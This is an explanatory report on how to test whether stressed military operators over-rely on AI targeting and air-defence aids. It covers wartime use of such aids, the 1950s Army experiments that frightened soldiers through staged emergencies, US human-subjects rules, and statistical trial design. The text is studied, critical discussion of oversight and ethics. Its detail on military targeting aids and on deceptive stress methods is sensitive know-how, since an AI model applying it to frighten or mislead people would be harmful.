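Armed forces now use AI aids in real operations, which have all the pressure that trials lack. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. With it, senior commanders reportedly got in minutes what used to take hours or days. Before the war, about 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues still describe the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

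In Seck (2026), *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, describes another system. AI "bots" converted top-secret intelligence about threats to a lower classification and sent it to cockpits and drone stations in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes. People were "on the loop", which normally means that they supervise a system and can step in but don't approve each item. Conley told a Senate committee that the Air Force had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days.

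He may well be right, since a crew that learns of a missile battery half an hour late may already have flown over it. But to count the aircraft saved, analysts have to estimate how many would have been lost without the tool, and this is harder because Iran's defences and the crews' routes were changing too. The published account also omits how often the tool sent a wrong warning or left out a real threat, and whether anybody noticed. Nobody could check much in two or three seconds, so any checking must have happened afterwards or in the cockpit, where the crew might have had no other source to check against.

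Records of approvals alone would not show whether operators had checked an aid's recommendations. If an aid is right about 98% of targets, careful operators who catch every error will approve 98% of its recommendations, but so will operators who read nothing and reject one in 50 at random. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know which evidence each operator opened, how long they looked at it, and which recommendations were wrong. Which recommendations were wrong is often the hardest to establish in a war, because nobody may be able to visit the site, and the later assessment may rely on the same images that misled the aid. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep such records secret.

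Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Israeli analysts had only seconds to approve Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, quick approval may have been a much smaller part of the problem than those reports suggested. A timestamped log could help decide between these accounts, but none is public.

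The fullest public records tend to come from disasters, which are an unrepresentative sample. Kahn and colleagues say that the Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress, which would make it a case of underreliance. The Patriot crews in 2003 accepted a wrong classification. These cases show that both errors can happen in combat, but not which is more common, because a crew that rightly overrules its aid and lets an airliner pass seldom prompts an inquiry.

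Wartime logs could make trials more realistic even without a judgement on whether the operator or the aid was right. Trial designers now mostly have to guess how many seconds operators usually have to decide, how long they have been awake, how many other tasks they have open and how often the aid changes its recommendation. Logs could supply these figures, and an armed force could give them to its own testers as ranges without revealing any targets.

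## What may be done to service members in the name of realism?

In the late 1950s, researchers working for the US Army set out to make trainees fear death or injury (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962, *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man*). They convinced trainees that their aircraft was about to crash-land, or that artillery was firing on them by mistake. The trainees were "unaware that they were serving in an experiment" (Berkun, 1964, *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*). Participants in nearly all other trials know that nobody means to harm them. These experiments avoided that problem through deception, but a US review board would almost certainly reject them today.

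### Fear by deception

The researchers had begun without deception. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes an exercise in which soldiers crossed rope bridges 60 feet above the ground while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Most of the soldiers said they found it exciting and enjoyable, and their performance showed little sign of stress. In another exercise, one group went through three days and nights of harassment with little sleep and small, cold rations, while a control group played cards and relaxed. The groups' test results did not differ measurably, and the card players tended to be more upset.

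Berkun and colleagues concluded that soldiers generally believe the Army won't expose them to real harm outside combat, so a danger would frighten them only if it looked like an accident. In the aircraft experiment, soldiers boarded a plane, supposedly for a study of altitude. They then heard that engine and landing-gear trouble would force a crash landing, and filled in emergency forms that were really a test of performance.

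In the artillery experiment, each soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon, identifying passing aircraft from a folder of pictures. After about 25 minutes he overheard reports of shells landing in the wrong place, and the first of six hidden TNT charges exploded on the canyon side. His command post said a helicopter would fetch him, but that it had lost his position and was not receiving his radio. For the next 40 minutes, hidden wires recorded how quickly he followed instructions for repairing the transmitter. Control soldiers had the same faulty radio but no explosions. Some had to repair it to continue the exercise, and others had to repair it to get food and water.

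Ten of the 29 soldiers who thought they were under fire fled their posts, while none of the 40 controls did. Those who stayed were no slower on average than the controls, though their times varied more on three of the four measures. Their stress ratings averaged 8.2 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 7.1 for the controls, which was not a significant difference. The rating scale would therefore have failed as a manipulation check, even though a third of the men had fled.

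A further experiment made soldiers think they had hurt someone else. A soldier connected wires in a bunker and threw a switch, which set off a five-pound charge in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom said a man was badly injured, asked whether the soldier had done the wiring correctly and told him to telephone for help. The telephone did not work. In later messages, the soldier heard that the military police would want to question him.

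The 28 soldiers in this emergency were slower to start and to finish repairing the telephone than soldiers who thought they were taking a test. One gave up on a panel because it was screwed down, although there was a screwdriver on the shelf. Another decided the messages were not meant for him and sat doing nothing. Blood samples from 15 of 16 stressed men showed a drop in one type of white cell, which researchers at the time took as a sign of stress.

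The deceptions were mostly convincing. Berkun and colleagues excluded three men from the artillery group because they said they had realised the emergency was staged. In the injury experiment, seven of the 28 men realised they were being deceived when an interviewer arrived and handed them a stress questionnaire. The researchers dropped another idea, in which a medic pretended to have injected air into a man's bloodstream, because the men either disproved the claim or didn't see why it mattered.

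The artillery experiment came close to testing how a frightened operator uses a decision aid, because the soldier's cover job was to identify aircraft, but the researchers measured only how he repaired the radio. If they had replaced the folder of pictures with an aid that was sometimes wrong, they could have recorded whether he checked its labels before and after the shelling began, though nobody seems to have run that experiment.

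### Safeguards and objections

The researchers did take precautions. They chose only men in the Army's two highest categories of physical and mental fitness, watched or listened to them throughout and kept medical staff nearby. A psychologist explained the deception as soon as it ended, and the men talked it over with the researchers that evening. In a second interview one or two weeks later, none reported unpleasant after-effects, and they said they were pleased to have taken part.

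That is somewhat reassuring, but researchers from the same Army project asked the questions, and a trainee might hesitate to complain to them. A week or two is also a short time to look for lasting harm. Some men had spent 45 minutes believing they had maimed another soldier, and others had run across rough country in what they thought was an artillery barrage.

Berkun and colleagues did not ask for volunteers, because the men had to be surprised and because volunteers might differ from other soldiers. The design worked only because nobody had a chance to refuse. The case is uncomfortable partly because both reasons for not asking are scientifically sound.

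The experiments also weakened the trust they depended on. If soldiers learn that the Army stages accidents to see how they react, some may treat the next real emergency as a test. A military that repeats the method often will make its people slower to respond to real alarms.

### What US rules require now

The main protections are in Title 32, Part 219 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the Department of Defense's version of the Common Rule, a policy shared by many federal agencies. An institutional review board, a committee that examines risks and consent arrangements, must approve any study that is not exempt. Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 adds rules for military research. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* sets out the instruction's main requirements as amended in July 2025.

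What may be done to service members depends largely on whether a study involves more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The instruction excludes the risks that service members face on duty from this comparison, so a researcher cannot classify a frightening trial as minimal risk on the grounds that soldiers are sometimes shot at. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* policy similarly applies an absolute standard, in which "daily life" means the same thing whoever is being studied.

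Section 980 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects*, forbids the Department of Defense from funding research on a person as an experimental subject without informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense can waive this only to develop a medical product that the armed forces need and that may directly benefit the subject. A decision aid for air defence isn't a medical product, so the waiver would not cover its trial, and explaining everything afterwards, as Berkun and colleagues did, would not be enough.

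The Common Rule still allows some deception. A review board can approve a consent process that leaves out some information if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise and the omission doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell the subjects the rest afterwards.

The Common Rule also exempts research involving "benign behavioral interventions", which, in the wording reproduced by Oregon State University, must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. One of the examples is solving puzzles under various noise conditions, so a short simulator session with a tight deadline and some background noise might qualify. If researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed beforehand to be misled. The U.S. Air Force's *Protection of Human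 Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards in DoD-Conducted* (2024) introduced a requirement to review the scientific merit of exempt studies as well.

Advance consent works better for some deceptions than for others. Soldiers who have agreed that they may be lied to during an exercise will suspect that the first stray shell is staged. But operators can agree to a trial without knowing which of the aid's labels are wrong, and not knowing does them no harm during the session.

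Debriefing matters even for this mild deception. In the target-search experiment at New Mexico State University, people who learned to comply with a reliable aid under time pressure kept complying later. Similarly, an operator who spends a day with an aid full of planted errors could return to the unit with an unfounded distrust of the real product. The researchers should tell operators how often the aid was wrong, why, and how its error rate compares with that of the version in service.

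### Rank, recruitment and pay

A sergeant's request for volunteers can sound like an order. Under the instruction, superiors may not influence whether their subordinates take part, and may not be present when researchers recruit those subordinates or ask for their consent. When a study involves more than minimal risk and researchers recruit in a group, the review board must also appoint an ombudsperson who is independent of the research team. The ombudsperson attends the recruitment, checks that the researchers describe the study accurately and make clear that taking part is voluntary, and should be available to hear concerns.

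The lead investigator still needs the command's approval to carry out the study. If taking part could affect people's fitness for duty, the consent form must say so and advise them to seek guidance from their command first. In Smith and colleagues' study of sonar operators, for example, each participant got approval from an officer in charge before consenting. Such approval prevents a unit from losing people it needs the next morning, but the officer also learns who wanted to volunteer.

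An ombudsperson protects people while they are deciding whether to join a study. Older rules focused more on protecting them after they joined. Those rules required a research monitor for studies with more than minimal risk, according to *DoD Requirements for Human Subjects Research*, a 2013 training module from the Naval Postgraduate School. Michigan State's account of the 2025 instruction doesn't list a monitor. Whether or not the rules require it, a trial that keeps crews awake for two nights ought to have an independent person on hand who can stop it, because the experimenters want complete data and exhausted participants may be poor judges of whether to continue.

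The instruction generally forbids paying personnel for taking part in research while on duty, with limited exceptions such as giving blood. Pay can also pressure participants to continue, especially if it depends on finishing. Smith and colleagues' participants could withdraw without penalty, but they received their $525 on completing the whole study. Somebody who has been awake for 20 hours might stay for the money. Paying for each completed session would weaken that incentive.

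In Britain, a central committee, the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee, reviews research on people that the ministry conducts or sponsors, under rules in Joint Service Publication 536. Some of its members come from outside the ministry. Because it is central, it can compare a proposal with others from across the services, whereas US military research may go to any one of many review boards.

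British experience also shows why a volunteer's signed consent is not enough. In 1953 the airman Ronald Maddison died after scientists at the Porton Down research centre put the nerve agent sarin on his arm. He had volunteered, but other servicemen in the centre's experiments later said they had thought they were helping research on the common cold. In 2004 an inquest jury found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed.

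### When is a trial research?

An army might keep an air-defence crew awake for 36 hours and then test how well the crew works with a labelling aid. If the purpose is to learn how sleep loss affects reliance on aids in general, this is research on human subjects, and the crew members can refuse. If it is an operational test of whether the aid is fit for combat, it does not count as human-subjects research under Instruction 3216.02. The exclusion refers to the definition of operational testing in section 139 of Title 10, which calls for "realistic combat conditions".

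A crew is equally tired whether a trial is classed as research or as an operational test. But in an operational test, the crew has no right under the research rules to a review board, a consent form or an ombudsperson, and those rules don't bar its commander from the room. A commander can also order the crew to take part. Safety rules and the limits on lawful orders still apply, but they don't give an operator the right to leave because the test has become too unpleasant.

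There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. An army has to find out whether its equipment works, and section 139 specifies "typical military users". If everyone could decline, the remaining crews might be keener and tougher than those who would use the aid in war. But Berkun and colleagues gave much the same reason for not seeking volunteers, and that reason would justify nearly anything if it were enough on its own.

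A trial called a "test" can still fall under the rules for research on people. The Code of Federal Regulations defines research to include testing and evaluation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies beyond the case at hand. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards in DoD-Supported Research* (2002) likewise described its purpose as protecting people in research, development, test and evaluation.

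Developmental testing, which takes place while equipment is still changing, is harder to classify. For software programmes, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) calls for developmental tests in which real operators work through complete missions in a controlled environment, partly to collect data on how they use the system. The exclusion for operational tests doesn't mention developmental tests, but another exclusion may cover them if their sole aim is to assess a defence programme and only the officials responsible for that programme will use the results.

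This gives test organisers an incentive not to publish. If they plan to share what they learned about tired operators with other services, they may need a review board's approval and the operators' consent. If the results stay within the programme office, they may need neither. Operators in an unpublished trial would then have less protection, even though the trial does less to help other crews.

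Training exercises raise a similar difficulty. An exercise that only prepares a crew for war is not research, however demanding it is. If a scientist later analyses recordings that identify the crew members, that analysis may be research, but by then the crew has already been through the exercise. For research that the department conducts, only designated officials may decide whether the rules apply, so a test team can't settle the question alone.

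A sensible limit would depend on what the operators would have gone through anyway. If a crew was due to stand an all-night watch, recording its use of the aid adds little risk. Keeping the crew awake for an extra night is different, because the testers are then manipulating people as well as testing software. The Common Rule lets department heads extend its protections to research activities it doesn't otherwise cover. The Pentagon could apparently do the same for operational tests that add a severe stressor, by asking for independent review and letting operators opt out of that part.

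The present arrangement can seem backwards. Ranes and colleagues obtained review-board approval to have 17 Army aviators do a computer task for a few five-minute runs, yet a far more exhausting operational test could go ahead without such approval.

### Sleep loss, shocks and images of casualties

The main danger of a night without sleep may come after the trial. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid reported that people awake for 24 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination test as people with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10%, above the usual US limit for drivers. Researchers who let an exhausted operator drive home would expose other road users to a risk they never accepted.

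The safest arrangement is to have participants sleep on site, as the Army's helicopter pilots did after 34 hours awake. If participants go home instead, the researchers should provide a driver. The unit also has to keep participants away from vehicles, aircraft and weapons until they have recovered, so it needs to plan the duty roster before the trial starts.

Medical screening should exclude people for whom sleep loss is unusually dangerous, such as those with epilepsy, in whom it can trigger seizures, or bipolar disorder, in whom it can trigger mania. Screening has its own risk in the armed forces, because a pilot who reports a sleep disorder may lose the right to fly. The instruction requires the consent form to mention any risk of losing a clearance, credential or privileged duty, and researchers should explain that risk before asking the medical questions.

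A threat of mild electric shock is easier to justify than a night awake, although it sounds more alarming. Operators agree to the strength beforehand and can stop at any time. The method needs no deception, because people will be tense even if researchers truthfully tell them on the consent form that they may receive up to five shocks. Because shocks hurt, the study would not meet the "painless" condition for a benign intervention. Researchers would also have to exclude people with heart conditions or implanted devices.

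Images of casualties may be the hardest of the three to judge in advance. A photograph of a burnt vehicle may be unpleasant for a minute for one operator but far more distressing for another who lost a friend in such a vehicle. Asking everyone about past trauma would identify some of the people at risk, but service members may conceal it to protect their careers. It would be better to describe the images plainly beforehand and let anyone decline without giving a reason. A clinician outside the chain of command should be available on the day and some weeks later.

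Researchers also need a good reason to think the images will help. Holbrook and colleagues couldn't show what their pictures of civilians had added, because they had no comparison group that didn't see them. A board that weighs participants' distress against what a study could teach should ask for such a group before it approves the pictures.

### Does refusing a harsh trial move the risk to combat?

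Supporters of realistic trials can argue that someone will face the risk anyway. If an army never tests an aid with exhausted crews, the first exhausted crew to use it will be in a war. A hidden fault may then harm airliner passengers, who were not asked for their consent either. The operators in a trial at least have doctors nearby and an experimenter who can stop it.

This is a serious argument and can justify some discomfort, but it depends on the trial finding something that would change how the army builds or uses the aid. Suppose an aid has ten serious faults. A trial with rested operators and a short deadline would reveal eight of them, and a trial with terrified operators would reveal those eight and one more. Only the additional fault counts in favour of the harsher trial.

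The Berkun experiments are a warning that a trial can terrify people without producing much that an army needs to know. They frightened people more effectively than almost any trial since, but they mainly measured how fast soldiers could rewire a radio or telephone. Hilton Bialek, one of the researchers, told the 1959 symposium that such tasks did not cover the range of behaviour relevant to combat.

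Critics also doubt that people who live under orders can consent freely. The recruitment rules help, but a young soldier may still worry about looking weak in front of the others, or that the sergeant will find out. This doubt can be taken too far. Service members can evidently decline, since none of Wilson and colleagues' drone operators gave up a free day for a simulator session. They also choose dangerous work, and it would be odd to say that an adult may agree to fight but not to lose a night's sleep in a laboratory. The more a trial could hurt someone's health or career, the stronger the evidence should be that they can refuse without consequences.

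Researchers can answer many of the questions with milder stressors. A deadline, a crowded screen and a night awake with proper care afterwards can all show whether operators stop checking an aid's labels, and the threat of a shock adds some fear without deceiving anyone. None of these can show what operators do when they believe they are about to die. An army could learn that only from wartime records or by repeating what Berkun and colleagues did, which is rightly ruled out.

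## How should a trial be designed so that its result can be trusted?

Suppose an air-defence force is about to buy an aid that recommends whether to engage each approaching aircraft. The force wants to know whether operators will follow the aid's mistakes more often after a night awake, under a short deadline, or under both conditions together. It can test this in a simulator without frightening them, but it has no standard design to copy. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, acknowledges that the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

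### The conditions

The trial has four conditions: rested with a long deadline, rested with a short one, tired with a long one and tired with a short one. It needs all four because nobody can predict the joint effect of lost sleep and a short deadline by adding up their separate effects. In each condition, one group of operators does the task with the aid and another does the same task without it.

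Operators with the aid see 60 aircraft per condition. The aid is right about 54 and wrong about six. In three of the errors it recommends engaging a friendly aircraft, and in the other three it recommends letting a hostile one through. The errors are split evenly because an operator may well be warier of one mistake than the other.

The aid has to give both right and wrong advice in every condition. Otherwise the testers can't tell whether a stressor has made operators more willing to accept any advice or worse at spotting bad advice. Operators who saw only wrong advice would also soon learn to do the opposite of what the aid recommended.

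The planted errors should be ones the aid would make in use. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires a set of test data that the developers never see. Testers can run the aid on that data and collect its real mistakes, which will usually be more plausible than invented ones. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, but the precaution makes sense there too. Real mistakes tend to involve difficult aircraft, so the testers also need equally difficult aircraft that the aid gets right, or they will be comparing hard cases with easy ones.

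The script fixes each aircraft's true identity, but an operator can make a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, a plan for the Navy programme's first experiment, Riffenburgh (1991) proposed that experienced officers work through the scenarios beforehand, stopping at each decision point to agree on the value of each possible action. He thought this would take about a day. If such a panel works without the aid's advice, its judgements show which of the aid's errors a careful officer could have caught.

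### Why some operators must work without the aid

Tired people make more mistakes with or without an aid. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of friendly aircraft that operators wrongly engage.

| Operators | Unaided | Aid wrongly recommends engaging | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| After a night awake | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

The unaided group has to work in every condition, not only when rested and unhurried. Suppose the aid gives wrong advice, and the error rate of operators using it rises from 30% when they are rested to 45% when they are tired. If the error rate of unaided operators also rises by 15 points, the wrong advice does no more damage when operators are tired. A force that tested only the aided operators would miss this and conclude that tiredness makes people defer to the machine.

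Conversely, a change can appear only when people have advice. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the prospect of winning or losing money made people's answers more accurate only when they had AI advice. If the experiments had tested only people with advice, the researchers might have concluded that money makes people more accurate in general.

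Participants in those experiments could also decline to answer, and AI advice made them less willing to do so. If real operators can wait or ask another unit, the simulator should let them. If the only options were "engage" and "hold", researchers couldn't tell whether a crew had stopped asking for help.

### Choosing the deadlines and the lost sleep

Testers need to time rested operators with no limit before setting the deadlines. Suppose half of the decisions take less than 24 seconds, nearly all take less than 50, and a practised operator can check the flight data in 12. A 60-second limit would put hardly anyone under pressure. An 18-second limit would be tight but leave time for the check, so an operator who accepted a wrong recommendation would have had a chance to catch it. An eight-second limit would be too short for the check, and the trial would mostly measure guessing.

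For the session without sleep, operators get up at 7 a.m. and start the test at 9 a.m. the next day, after 26 hours awake. They do the rested session at the same hour after a normal night's sleep, so that their body clocks are at the same point in both. The force should check these figures against its own duty rosters and likely engagements. If its crews often have 18 seconds to decide but are never awake for more than 16 hours, it should choose a different amount of lost sleep.

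Testing an aid only under the harshest conditions is risky, according to *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Such a trial may find problems, but when every condition is severe at once, testers can't tell what caused them or draw conclusions about any other conditions. If an aid fails with exhausted operators and a five-second limit, for example, testers won't know whether it needs a clearer display or the force just needs a better roster.

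The trial should show the aid's advice at the moment the real system would show it. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment on decisions under time pressure in which people responded faster when they saw the advice before making an initial decision than when they saw it afterwards. Accuracy was similar. If the timing of the advice differed between conditions, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the deadline.

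### The order of the sessions

Each operator does one session rested and one tired, a week apart, and works under both the short and the long deadline in each. Half of the operators do the tired session first. Within each of these groups, half start their sessions with the short deadline and half with the long one, which gives four orders with equal numbers of operators.

Without such balancing, practice can look like an effect of the aid or the stressor. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, all the pathologists worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of their improvement could have come from seeing the images again. The air-defence trial uses four sets of 60 aircraft so that no operator sees the same aircraft twice. Each set appears equally often in each condition, so that no condition has easier aircraft than another.

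Balancing the order of the blocks doesn't remove habits that carry over, such as complying with an aid after the time pressure has gone, so the testers should also do a comparison using only the operators' first blocks. The aided and unaided groups should be different people, because somebody who has just lost an aid may work worse than somebody who never had one.

Operators also shouldn't find out during the trial which of their decisions were right. Riffenburgh planned to withhold outcomes because a crew that had fired on an Iranian aircraft in one scenario might treat the next one differently. Withholding outcomes makes the trial less realistic, because crews in service do sometimes learn that the aid was wrong, and a trial without feedback can't measure how well they adjust.

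### Checks and rules to fix beforehand

Before the first session, the testers should write down what will count as "tired" and "hurried". For sleep loss, they might require average sleepiness to rise by at least two points on the nine-point Karolinska scale and reactions in the vigilance task to slow by at least 10%. A wrist monitor could confirm that nobody napped. For the deadline, they might require operators to rate the 18-second condition as clearly more rushed. They might also check how many decisions fall in the last few seconds.

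It is also useful to check whether participants notice differences in the aid's quality. In Wilson and colleagues' study, drone operators with the more accurate aid gave similar answers on trust questionnaires to the other operators, but rated their aid as analysing problems more consistently. They had apparently noticed the difference in quality, so the similar trust scores were not simply due to a failure to see it.

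The testers must also decide in advance what to do with operators who miss the deadline. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* describes how several laboratories repeated a 2012 study which had found that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. About 65% of the participants failed to keep to the time limits, and whether the result held up depended on including them in the analysis. Leaving out slow people can bias the comparison, because those who remain under a short limit are the naturally quick ones, who may differ from the full group under the long limit. The main analysis should therefore include everybody in the condition they were assigned to.

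A trial needs rules for stopping individual operators and for stopping the whole trial. An operator stops if they ask to, or if a clinician independent of the testers judges it unsafe to continue. The trial stops when it reaches its planned number of operators. If the testers also check the results halfway and stop if p < 0.05, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. With five such checks, it is about 14%. They can check early if they set a stricter threshold for each check.

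### An aid can surprise an operator only once

An operator who has seen an aid give only good advice may stop checking it. Researchers can use the aid's first mistake to measure how much the operator still checks, but the mistake also warns the operator, who can't be surprised in the same way again. They can therefore observe each person's response to a first failure only once.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured the effect of a single failure. In their experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system like the one in the researchers' later study of sleep loss. All the students received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after five or 20 correct ones, and half had also received one at the very start.

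| Students | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 2 of 44 |

Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure gradually regained most of their trust in the aid, but they still checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not. A run of good advice after a failure therefore does not fully undo its effects on operators, at least within a two-hour session.

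The experiment had two features worth copying. Students in every group expected five 30-minute blocks, so they couldn't guess that the end was near and become more alert. And the simulation stopped as soon as they had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, so the researchers could ask straight away what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings. Four had opened them but could not correctly recall what they showed, and one had understood that they contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway. From a log of clicks alone, the researchers would have counted those last five as having made a complete check.

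Whether first failures matter depends on how often the real aid is wrong. If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator who handles 50 aircraft in a watch has only a 0.5% chance of finishing a first watch without meeting an error. Repeated errors are the right test for such an aid, because the force needs to know how operators treat it once they know its faults. If an aid is wrong once in 10,000 aircraft, most operators will have seen no errors before the dangerous one.

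The worked trial can measure both the response to a first failure and later reliance on the aid. The aid makes its first mistake late in each operator's first block, after about 50 correct recommendations, which gives one first-failure observation per operator. Responses to later mistakes show how much operators rely on an aid they know to be fallible. Operators who have finished must not warn colleagues who have yet to start, which is hard to prevent if half of a unit goes through the trial on Monday and the other half on Thursday.

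### What seven errors against one can support

In the Berlin sleep-loss experiment, seven of 16 rested students and one of 16 tired students followed the aid's only wrong diagnosis. Fisher's exact test takes the total of eight errors as fixed and gives the probability that chance alone would divide them so unevenly. There are 10,518,300 ways to pick eight students out of 32. In 195,910 of them, no more than one of the eight is in the tired group. Doubling that number, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives

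p = 391,820 / 10,518,300 ≈ 0.037

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but one or two students could have moved it across.

| Errors when rested | Errors when tired | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.22 |

Too few people took part to show how large the effect is, though the experiment and the arithmetic are otherwise sound. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 7 to 61 percentage points, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

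More people help less than one might hope. The nine errors against two in *Misuse of automation* came from 88 students, and Fisher's test still gives p = 0.049. (The researchers used a chi-squared test, which is less strict with small counts, and reported p < 0.03.)

### How many operators?

To plan a first-failure trial, the force has to decide how large a change it needs to detect. Suppose 20% of rested operators follow the first wrong recommendation, and the force would change its rosters if 40% of tired operators did. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% level, the number of operators in each group is

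n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.4 and p̄ is their average, 0.3. This gives (1.27 + 0.53)² / 0.04, or about 82 operators per group. If the testers plan to use Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, they need about 91.

Operators in the same crew are not independent, because a suspicious crew leader makes the others more suspicious. A trial that uses crews therefore needs more operators. How many more depends on the crew size and the within-crew correlation, which is 0 if crew members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always behave identically. For crews of four with a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 82 operators per group become about 132, or 33 crews. If each crew makes a single joint decision, the correlation is effectively 1 and the multiplier is 4, so each group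 needs 82 crews.

| Rise in commission errors | Independent operators per group | Operators per group in crews of four |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 294 | 472 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 | 132 |
| 20% to 60% | 23 | 40 |

Assuming a large effect lowers the number of people required in the table, but it can leave a trial too small. Wilson and colleagues planned for 34 operators because similar studies had found differences in trust of about one standard deviation. The pandemic limited them to 22, and the difference they found was less than a fifth of that size. Even 34 would have been too few, since detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes nearly 800 people. DOT&E recommends basing the effect size on what would matter to the people who fight with the system, as well as on earlier data.

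The starting rate also matters and is hard to guess. In the Berlin group's earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 20% and 75% of participants followed the first wrong diagnosis.

DOT&E also warns against calculating statistical power only for a system's overall average. A trial with enough data to show that teams are right 90% of the time might still have far too little to show whether fatigue matters. In the four-condition trial, 164 aided operators, 41 starting in each condition, would be enough to detect a 20-point effect of either lost sleep or the deadline on first failures. Detecting whether lost sleep adds 20 points more under the short deadline than under the long one would take about four times as many, or roughly 650. Subtracting the errors that unaided operators make would require still more operators, and few armed forces have that many trained for any one system.

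### What a programme with 20 operators can do

With two groups of ten operators, a first-failure trial would detect a rise from 20% to 40% only about 6% of the time, which is too rarely to justify the loss of a night's sleep.

Testing each operator both rested and tired is a better use of the same people than splitting them into two groups. Each operator meets 12 wrong recommendations in each state, and the two sets of results are compared with each other, so differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. If the effect of fatigue varies between operators with a standard deviation of about 15 points, 20 operators give a better than 90% chance of detecting an average rise from 20% to 40% in the share of wrong recommendations accepted. The chance of detecting a 20-point interaction between fatigue and the deadline is only slightly above 50%. Testers can keep an unaided comparison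 by taking the aid offline for 12 randomly chosen aircraft in each condition.

This approach has two weaknesses. It measures reliance on an aid that operators have already seen make a mistake, and operators may become so careful that hardly any overreliance is left to change, as with the two errors among 44 students.

Riffenburgh faced an even tighter limit, as he expected only five or six suitable crews over several months and had to wait about two years before using the same crew again. He planned nine separate scenarios for each crew and suggested adding stressors at half of the decision points. He argued that each crew would provide nine observations if the scenarios were independent, but that assumption is optimistic. If results from the same crew had a correlation of 0.2, the 54 scenarios completed by six crews would be worth about 21 independent ones for estimating how well crews do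 in general. They would be worth more for comparing stressed and unstressed decisions by the same crew. However, lost sleep can't be limited to one decision the way a deadline can, and stress from one scenario may last into the next.

Testers can use Bayesian pooling to borrow information from earlier trials. Suppose three of ten rested operators follow the first wrong recommendation. The testers could add the nine errors among 44 students in *Misuse of automation*, but count each student as a quarter of an operator because the people and the task were different. The students then add 2.25 errors from 11 people, so the pooled estimate is 5.25 out of 21, or 25%.

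The choice of a quarter is a judgement, and the choice of study matters as much. Rested students in the sleep-loss experiment followed the wrong diagnosis at more than twice the rate reported in *Misuse of automation*, although the same laboratory ran both studies with much the same software. A force would therefore get a different answer depending on which study it pooled its results with. The testers should fix the sources and weights before collecting data, and publish the unpooled result alongside the pooled one.

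Testing in stages also makes the most of a small number of specialists. A laboratory can run the first-failure comparison on a few hundred students or recruits, with a simpler task. The 20 operators then do the repeated-measures trial in a realistic simulator, with only the stressors that mattered in the laboratory. Finally, a few crews use the aid on a field exercise, where testers check whether the results fall within the range they expected from the simulator trial. This fits existing practice. The Department of Defense (2023) describes tests with real operators in a controlled environment as a way to reduce risk in the operational test, and DOT&E's *STAT Guidance 3.0* asks planners to explain how they are using previous knowledge.

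Trials with students can show whether a stressor changes reliance on a decision aid at all, but they are a poor guide to how often specialists will err. West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public.

The programme can also make a more limited claim. If none of 20 tired operators follows the aid's first mistake, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of following it under those conditions is below about 14%. This doesn't show that tired operators are as careful as rested ones. An upper limit is enough for some purchases, but 14% is far too high for an aid that might recommend firing at an airliner.

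### Reporting the result

The trial report should give counts, separate right recommendations from wrong ones, and put unfinished decisions in their own columns. These invented results are for 20 operators.

| Condition | Wrong advice: accepted | Rejected | Timed out | Right advice: accepted | Rejected | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
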